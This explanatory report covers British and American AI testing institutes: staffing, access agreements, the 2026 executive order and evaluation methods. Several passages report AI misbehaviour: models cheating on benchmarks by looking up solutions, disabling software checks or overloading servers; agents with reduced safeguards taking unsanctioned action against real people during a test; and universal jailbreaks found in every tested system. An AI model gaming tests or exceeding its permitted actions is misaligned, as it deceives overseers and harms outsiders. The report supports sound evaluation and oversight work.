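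The appointments in August 2026 did not quite match the adverts. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete would become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. De Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, had helped set up the institute. Burnikell had worked there since it was a taskforce and had most recently led its research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

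In November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) listed both as the institute's "Directors". This suggests that Burnikell now fills the second leadership role under another title, but the institute may still be looking for a Chief Research Officer.

The larger change came at the end of September 2026, when Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, stepped back from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She did so because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

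Leung can still advise her former colleagues, but a vice-chair does not normally run a testing programme day to day. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer. At least three senior technical leaders have left their posts, including Leung, the chief scientist and the research director. Their departures may affect the quality of the institute's evaluations more than a change of director would.

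### Movement between institutes and developers

Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him for the US centre. Christiano joined the centre from a non-profit but had earlier worked at OpenAI, and the UK institute has also hired senior researchers from developers. These recruits know how developers test their own models and which weaknesses an outsider could miss. An institute that refused to hire them would have to learn much of this from the companies it was testing.

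These recruits may be too lenient with their former employers if they have friends there, own shares or hope to return. An evaluator who has never worked for a developer can also have a motive to be lenient, because a harsh report might spoil the chance of a better-paid job there. Neither institute appears to publish where its departing staff go, so the public cannot judge how often testers join the companies they have tested.

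A favourable judgement from government testers can be very valuable to a developer. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on new Anthropic models for about two weeks because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The researchers may well have been right, but the public had only the company's account of their view.

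Some evidence suggests that testers with industry backgrounds do report faults. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered. But developers write the system cards, so these lists cannot show whether the testers held anything back.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

British civil servants must declare any shares whose value they could raise through their work, and their department can tell them to sell. An official who owned shares in an AI developer would have to disclose them before testing its models. For up to two years after they leave, former officials may also need approval for a new job under the Business Appointment Rules. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby the government. The rules are strictest for senior officials, while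 many junior staff need approval only if the new job raises a particular concern, such as past dealings with the employer.

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a specific official matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The law also covers the interests of a company they are negotiating a job with, so an evaluator who starts talking to OpenAI about a job would normally have to stop testing its models. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials for one year from working on matters involving a recent employer, unless the agency authorises it.

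Former federal employees can join an AI developer immediately. They can never represent it before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part as officials, and senior ones must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. They can still help their new employer behind the scenes, for example by preparing its models for the next round of government tests, as long as they protect confidential information.

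Under these rules, Burns could have led the US centre and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic for a year. That would have been awkward, because the centre works with only a handful of leading developers and someone else would have had to handle one of the most important. But an agency can manage a conflict this way and still keep the specialist.

Longer waiting periods after government service would better protect an institute's independence, but they would make hiring harder. An engineer who takes a two-year post usually needs another job afterward, and developers are among the main employers in the field. If the government barred testers from joining those companies for a year, it would probably have to pay the testers during that year or recruit people who did not want to work there.

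## Getting access to models by agreement

Even an institute with good testers cannot test a closed model until the developer gives them access. In an access agreement, a developer agrees to open its models to government testers on stated terms. This establishes an ongoing relationship, but the testers still depend on the developer to provide each new model, and the developer can withhold one. Anthropic withheld one of its strongest models from the British testers in September 2026.

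### From promises to signed agreements

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to give the British institute that access. At least one did so soon afterwards. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a post by Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, about a pre-deployment test that Anthropic and the British institute ran on the model.

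In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", but they were not legally binding. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

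Britain signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These cover work with the institute as well as other aims, such as using AI in public services, and they are not legally binding either.

On 5 May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which terms had changed, but the stated purpose was different. In 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of advancing "the science of AI safety", while the 2026 announcement is about national security and "the state of international AI competition".

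By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The arrangement had therefore survived a change of president and changes to the centre's mission and name. The government was less consistent about publicising it. In June, Reuters reported that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (*Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, iTnews); NIST's text is still available.

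### What an agreement covers

NIST has described its agreements without publishing them in its announcements, so some of the terms that matter most are unknown.

The US centre can test models before and after release, but NIST has not publicly set a minimum number of days for testing beforehand. A developer could deliver a model two days before launch and technically allow pre-deployment testing, though the testers would have time for little more than running prepared questions. Access after release is also useful because developers keep adjusting safeguards and attackers keep finding new ways round them.

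It is also unclear who decides which models an agreement covers. The 2024 memoranda applied to "major new models". Henry de Zoete, director of the UK institute, has written that it tests "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which implies that it does not test every release. A developer could leave a model out by calling it a minor update. Version numbers are a poor guide to how significant a release is. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations, although its name suggests a small revision of Mythos 5.

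How much access testers have to a model affects what they can learn. Suppose a tester asks a model to write code that breaks into a bank's network, and the model refuses. The refusal is evidence that the safeguards work, but the tester still does not know whether the model could have written the code. A criminal who got past the safeguards could use any such ability. To measure that ability, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse. They also need the version the developer plans to release, to find out how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

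| Level of access | What testers can do with it | What is public about the institutes' access |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Give the model questions and tasks with its safeguards on | Available for any publicly released model |
| Reduced or removed safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | Developers "frequently" provide this to the US centre |
| Reasoning traces | Read the working text a model produces before its answer, which may show that it recognised a test | Not in NIST's announcement |
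| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | Run the model on their own computers, retrain it and study its internal workings | Available for open-weight models; not in NIST's announcement for closed ones |

The second row comes from NIST, which uses the word "frequently" and not "always". Developers evidently still decide case by case.

The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so testers cannot connect to the developer's public service. The developer may have to install the model on government-approved computers, which brings the government physically closer to the weights even if it never owns a copy.

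Developers that sign with the US centre also deal with other parts of the government. Evaluators from across government may join its tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. This gives developers better testers, since some know about threats that companies never hear of. It also means more officials learn about unreleased products.

NIST doesn't say in its May announcement whether a developer can review a draft report or withdraw from the agreement, two other terms that would show how independent the testers are. An explicit right to withdraw would add little to a non-binding memorandum, because a developer can stop cooperating without breaking any obligation. A right to review drafts could be harmless if the developer only corrected errors and removed trade secrets, but it could also let the developer soften the findings.

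*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, via KPBS, 2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between AI companies and outside evaluators. Government institutes have more standing than a small non-profit, but they have the same problem when they need a company's permission for the next test. Araujo and colleagues noted the same worry in 2024, writing that the first institutes' closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality.

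### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second way for the US government to get access to unreleased models, run by different agencies. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April. Anthropic had limited its release because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to weaken America's position in its competition with China.

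The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA is the military's signals intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides by comparing the model's hacking abilities with a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen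 their defences.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though many press accounts describe it as a period before public release. The public might wait considerably longer, because the partners also need time with the model first.

The bargaining was mainly over the length of the window. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. BGR also found that the May draft omitted the Commerce Secretary from the officials to be consulted. The signed order includes him, through the director of NIST.

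Even so, the body with the longest record of testing these models has a minor part in the new scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists NIST with the NSA and CISA as builders of the classified benchmark, but the order only requires the lead agencies to consult NIST. The order does not mention the US centre. The framework is also narrower than the centre's agreements. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

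The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection. The NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would lengthen a process that developers already consider too long, but published criteria would place almost no burden on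 them.

### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials negotiated the details with developers over the summer. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported at the start of July that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could have access. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

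CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework's text as of 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, set out the group's case that the public did not know what the framework contained, which companies took part or what legal authority it rested on. He also argued that the executive branch was now "choosing which companies can release their products". The order itself gives no agency the power to block a release, but without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether practice matches the order.

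The lawsuit has produced little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had sent the group 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the administration refused to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was therefore still secret in early November, three months after officials finished it.

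The government had to list the records it was withholding. The most detailed account of that list is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small website. It describes 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

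If that account is right, the government was clearing companies' partners about five weeks before the framework was complete, since the messages run from 25 June to 17 September. The government justified its secrecy by saying that it had derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Besides lending a model to testers for a month, a developer that takes part evidently also tells the White House who its customers are and lets officials help decide which of them come first.

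### British access and American consent

The same White House office became involved in British testing in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved organisations that did not include the UK institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

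De Zoete emphasised different points in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers business and trade. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official justified the request by saying that the government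 wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

Bloomberg and Mint described the request as a change. The official's claim fits the British test of Astra only if American testers had seen that model first, which neither government has confirmed. The request does resemble the June framework, in which the US government sees a covered model before other trusted partners do. Officials may have treated the British institute as another of those partners.

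The White House made a request rather than a legal order, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, because in June the government had used export controls to stop the company from giving foreigners its newest models. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, says the companies had to choose between shutting out the UK institute and displeasing the White House. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it had announced that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

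On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* carried Bloomberg's report that the United States had reversed its policy, and cited the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The official announcement, reported by WAM (2026), attributed the tests to "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

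British access to some of the newest American models therefore depended on Washington that autumn. It is less clear how many models were affected. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and the October announcement did not name every model under test. Britain may still not have received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident about the latest generation of models but made no promises about later ones.

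### Why developers agree

A developer that gives an institute early access takes on work and risk that the law does not require. The decision can be written as an inequality, which is only an illustration because nobody has measured its terms. A developer agrees when

T + R + A > D + L + E

Here T is the value of expert testing, R the gain in reputation and A the value of avoiding regulation or other government pressure. On the other side, D is the loss from delay, L the risk of leaks and E the risk of embarrassment.

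There is good evidence that expert testing is useful to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities found by the UK institute in their system cards, and a company would rather hear about those before an attacker finds them. Clark told Jackson that the American institute's work "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". The system cards are better evidence, because a policy chief would be expected to say at least that much when the agreement was announced. The value of T also depends on who else can do the work. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the companies that signed are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Good private auditors would make the institutes easier to replace, except where a test needs classified knowledge.

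Companies seem to gain more reputation from cooperating than they lose from refusing. Anthropic used the US centre's favourable view of its safeguards to defend itself when the government restricted its models in June. But when the company left the UK institute out in September, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with it. Ministers have little reason to shame a company whose goodwill they need for its next model. A refusal also does no harm to a company's reputation if the public never hears of it, and this one became known through a newspaper.

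The threat of regulation is weak in Britain, where the government has not produced an AI bill. In the United States, an early draft of the June order would reportedly have made testing mandatory. The administration can also hurt a developer without new rules. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute with Anthropic makes his prediction reasonable.

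A wish to avoid regulation does not easily explain why OpenAI has shared its models. On the day Trump signed the order, the company called for mandatory pre-release testing by the US centre, along with independent audits. It has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests a commercial motive as well as real concern about safety. Large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones, and the reviews might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI may therefore gain almost nothing by avoiding this kind of regulation.

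Delay is probably the main ordinary drawback of testing for developers. Companies pushed for a 14-day window when the government wanted 90 days, which suggests that the wait matters to them. Reuters noted in iTnews that testing could reduce profits if it slowed releases or led companies to change their models. Testing causes less delay if the institute works while the developer is still finishing its own checks. The Cabinet Office said in early September that the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", just before OpenAI began to release it, so that test seems to have fitted into the launch schedule. Short tests burden the developer less, partly because they give the testers less time.

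The evidence on leaks consists mainly of precautions against them. The June order requires the framework to include protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders. The drafters evidently expected developers to worry about these risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attempts to break the models. Developers therefore have to consider how officials will use what they learn, even if none of it leaks.

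Embarrassment seems to be the easiest risk for a developer to control. The American agreements of 2024 required no public reporting, so a bad result could stay between the developer and the government. The UK institute is more likely to embarrass a developer. It had published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 before Anthropic left it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept the newer model from every organisation outside the United States, and the White House had its own reasons for wanting the British to wait, so the exclusion is less likely to have been punishment for the publication.

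A company's benefits and risks from sharing the same model can also differ between two governments. In September 2026, Anthropic would have gained much the same testing benefits as before from sharing Mythos 5.1 with the UK institute, but it would have risked a quarrel with the government that had restricted its exports three months earlier. Britain could not make a comparable threat. Even a very capable institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

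### Models that need no agreement

Institutes don't have to bargain this way over open-weight models. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves, and they can publish their findings without worrying that the developer will refuse them the next model, because they can download that one too if the company keeps releasing its weights.

Institutes usually start testing open-weight models only after release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies. These models are also behind the best closed ones, recently by four to seven months in hacking skills, according to the UK institute's estimate. An institute that lost all its access agreements could still study dangerous abilities in depth, but on that estimate it would often start several months after closed models acquired them.

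## How an institute builds an evaluation

In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. To get that figure, the testers had to decide which attack to simulate, how to score it, how much computing power to give the model and how to tell a real success from a trick. Ministers and developers need to understand those decisions to judge how far to rely on the figure.

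### From a threat to a task

An evaluation begins with a threat. In the institute's simulated network, "The Last Ones", the threat is an intruder who already has access to a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected database. A simulated network like this, made up of practice computers with deliberate weaknesses, is called a cyber range. AISI says experts build its ranges. A machine-learning researcher would not necessarily know how intruders move from one computer to the next, or which mistakes companies tend to make.

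The institute already had simpler tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model looks for a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Each task tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The narrow tasks were also becoming too easy. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

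The Last Ones has about 20 computers on four sub-networks, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. Counting steps lets testers learn from failed attempts, because a model that stops at step 25 is more worrying than one that stops at step 5.

Nobody defends the test network, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers always include a route to the end. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. The UK institute agrees and is building defended ranges. Until it has results from them, it cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

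A score is also hard to interpret unless testers know how difficult the task is for a person. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. It timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The institute uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, a large difference for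 a government planning its defences.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Its weakness is the shortage of long tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Testers can therefore tell that the model's time horizon is long but cannot determine how long.

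### Inspect

The UK institute runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and has let anyone use and modify since May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, with the correct answers or grading instructions. The solver is the procedure for getting a response from the model. It may just pass the question to the model or let the model use tools over many turns. The scorer grades the result.

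The introductory example in AISI's *Inspect* tests whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must predict where she will look for it. The dataset lists "pantry" as the answer. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer and then criticise its own answer. Since the model may reply in a full sentence, the scorer uses a language model to check whether the reply is correct.

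A hacking task can have the same structure. The dataset describes the target, the solver gives the model a set of tools, and the scorer checks whether the model found the hidden string. Inspect can run the model's code in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate the code from other computers. Inspect also lets a person attempt the task under the same conditions, which makes human timings easier to compare with the model's results. To test another company's model, the researcher changes one setting and runs the evaluation again.

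Several outside groups have adopted Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, built its own evaluation platform on top of it. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. According to AISI, other government institutions also use Inspect, more than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 the institute added an *Engineering Playbook* on the surrounding infrastructure, including systems for containing risky tests and recording requests to developers' models.

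The UK institute's Inspect software saves other evaluators months of programming. It is probably one of the institute's more dependable forms of influence, because a group that builds on Inspect also adopts the institute's way of structuring and recording tests.

Evaluators who use the same software can still get results that are not comparable. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, researchers at the US centre had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access, so the researchers discovered the difference by reading other groups' records.

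### Running the model and checking the record

Testers have to decide how much work a model may do before they stop it. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the UK institute allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the institute expects it would have scored higher with more tokens. On the narrow tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million, to keep results comparable over the years. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

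A capability score applies only to the budget used in the test. An institute that reports what a model can do on a small budget may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. Testers also usually need a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

Testing a model with fewer restrictions can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation in which testers had given agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by some of those agents. The institute has since changed its security, and in October it acknowledged that work remained.

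After a run, testers check the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did, because a score of zero may reflect a refusal or a broken tool rather than a lack of skill. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers looked for such problems in 6,390 transcripts, many of which would fill dozens of pages.

People cannot read that much text closely for every model, so both institutes now use language models to pick out suspicious passages for human review. The UK institute and a company called Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US centre advised on the tool's features and contributed to a joint paper on how to design and check a language model used as a reviewer.

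### What 3 successes in 10 attempts can show

The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so 3 completions in 10 do not mean that its true success rate is 30 per cent. If every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another, testers can use the Wilson interval to estimate a plausible range. With p as the share of successes, n as the number of attempts and z as 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are

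[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos Preview, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is 0.356 and the margin on either side is 0.248, so the range is about 11 to 60 per cent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. For a model that failed all ten attempts, it would give a range of zero to zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

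| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95 per cent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best result reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

A single genuine completion proves that a model can carry out the whole attack under the test conditions. That may be enough for a government deciding whether to warn companies. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. At 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 per cent, and even at 11 per cent it is 44 per cent. But an early failure against a real company could alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

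The figures are much weaker evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one. The two versions' intervals overlap from 31 to 60 per cent. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37. This means that if the two versions were equally good and had nine completions between them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 37 per cent of the time. The institute would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent.

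Other results suggest an improvement. The later version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's range for industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Average progress is more informative than a count of completions because it includes progress made in failed attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

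Small changes in how many times a model completes a task deserve little attention. The UK institute first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and later gave the figure as 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute has since released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

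All ten attempts took place on one undefended network designed to be breakable. The intervals reflect only chance variation between attempts on that network, so they cannot be applied to companies in general. Running more attempts would narrow the intervals but would not make the network more realistic.

### A ladder of depth

Deep evaluation goes beyond sets of questions to long tasks, then trials with people, expert attempts to defeat safeguards, and the study of how a result arose. The Last Ones is a long task, one level deeper than a question set. The scientific question, time and access all influence how deep an institute goes.

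DualChem is a recent question set from the US centre. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed the set under a research agreement with the centre and released it in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 chemistry questions, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, in that an answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one.

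Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. Their accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, and the best model reached roughly 67 per cent. If each question is marked right or wrong, the top score on 600 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far smaller than the margin on ten attempts at a network. The models also disagreed considerably with experts about how serious the questions were. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

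These results come from Scale, which hopes to build more such tests for the government. The accuracy scores also don't measure how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. A novice might be unable to follow a correct answer, or might have found the same information in a textbook. To measure the extra help, known as uplift, researchers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

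Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. NIST has taken a similar approach with the AI Technology Evaluation, unveiled in July 2026, which uses exclusive data to grade models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good.

In a trial with people, researchers measure how a model affects someone's beliefs or performance. A large example is the UK institute's study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models, covering more than 700 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with a model, and the researchers compared the changes with those in control groups.

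Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A question set could not have established these findings because they depend on how people respond. However, the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and voters outside a study may end the conversation.

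Experts test safeguards by measuring how much effort it takes to make a model help with something it is supposed to refuse. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found one in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

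That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, but the comparison covers only two models. The result also depends on the testers' skill. A more skilled team might have needed two hours, and a less skilled one might have given up and concluded that the safeguards were sound. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. Automation could make such tests easier to repeat, but attackers can use it too.

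### Models that cheat on tests

A model can get the right result without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, researchers at the US centre, call this cheating when the model exploits a gap between a task's purpose and how testers implemented it. In December 2025 the centre published what it found when it searched its old transcripts with a language model and had people check the results.

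In some cases the model found the answer instead of working it out. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes looked up solutions that earlier competitors had posted online. In other cases, the model satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed some tests by disabling a check in the software instead of fixing the bug.

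| Test | Type of cheating | Share of attempts with a success due to cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the scorer without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (the centre's internal version) | Crashing the target without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

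The high rate on CVE-Bench seems to reflect poor test design as much as the models' behaviour. Models had to exploit a known software weakness to produce a certain effect, such as making a server stop responding. Several models from different companies instead got the same effect by overloading the server, often on the same few of the 15 tasks. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model examined tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded.

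Some of the centre's instructions had been unclear. It had not told models not to look up Cybench solutions. On CVE-Bench it had forbidden them to look up additional information, although human researchers would normally download and inspect the target's source code. The centre rewrote these rules, took its coding tests offline and limited its cyber tests to approved websites. Such restrictions make it harder for models to look up solutions, but they may also make a model appear less capable than it is, because a real attacker would have the whole internet.

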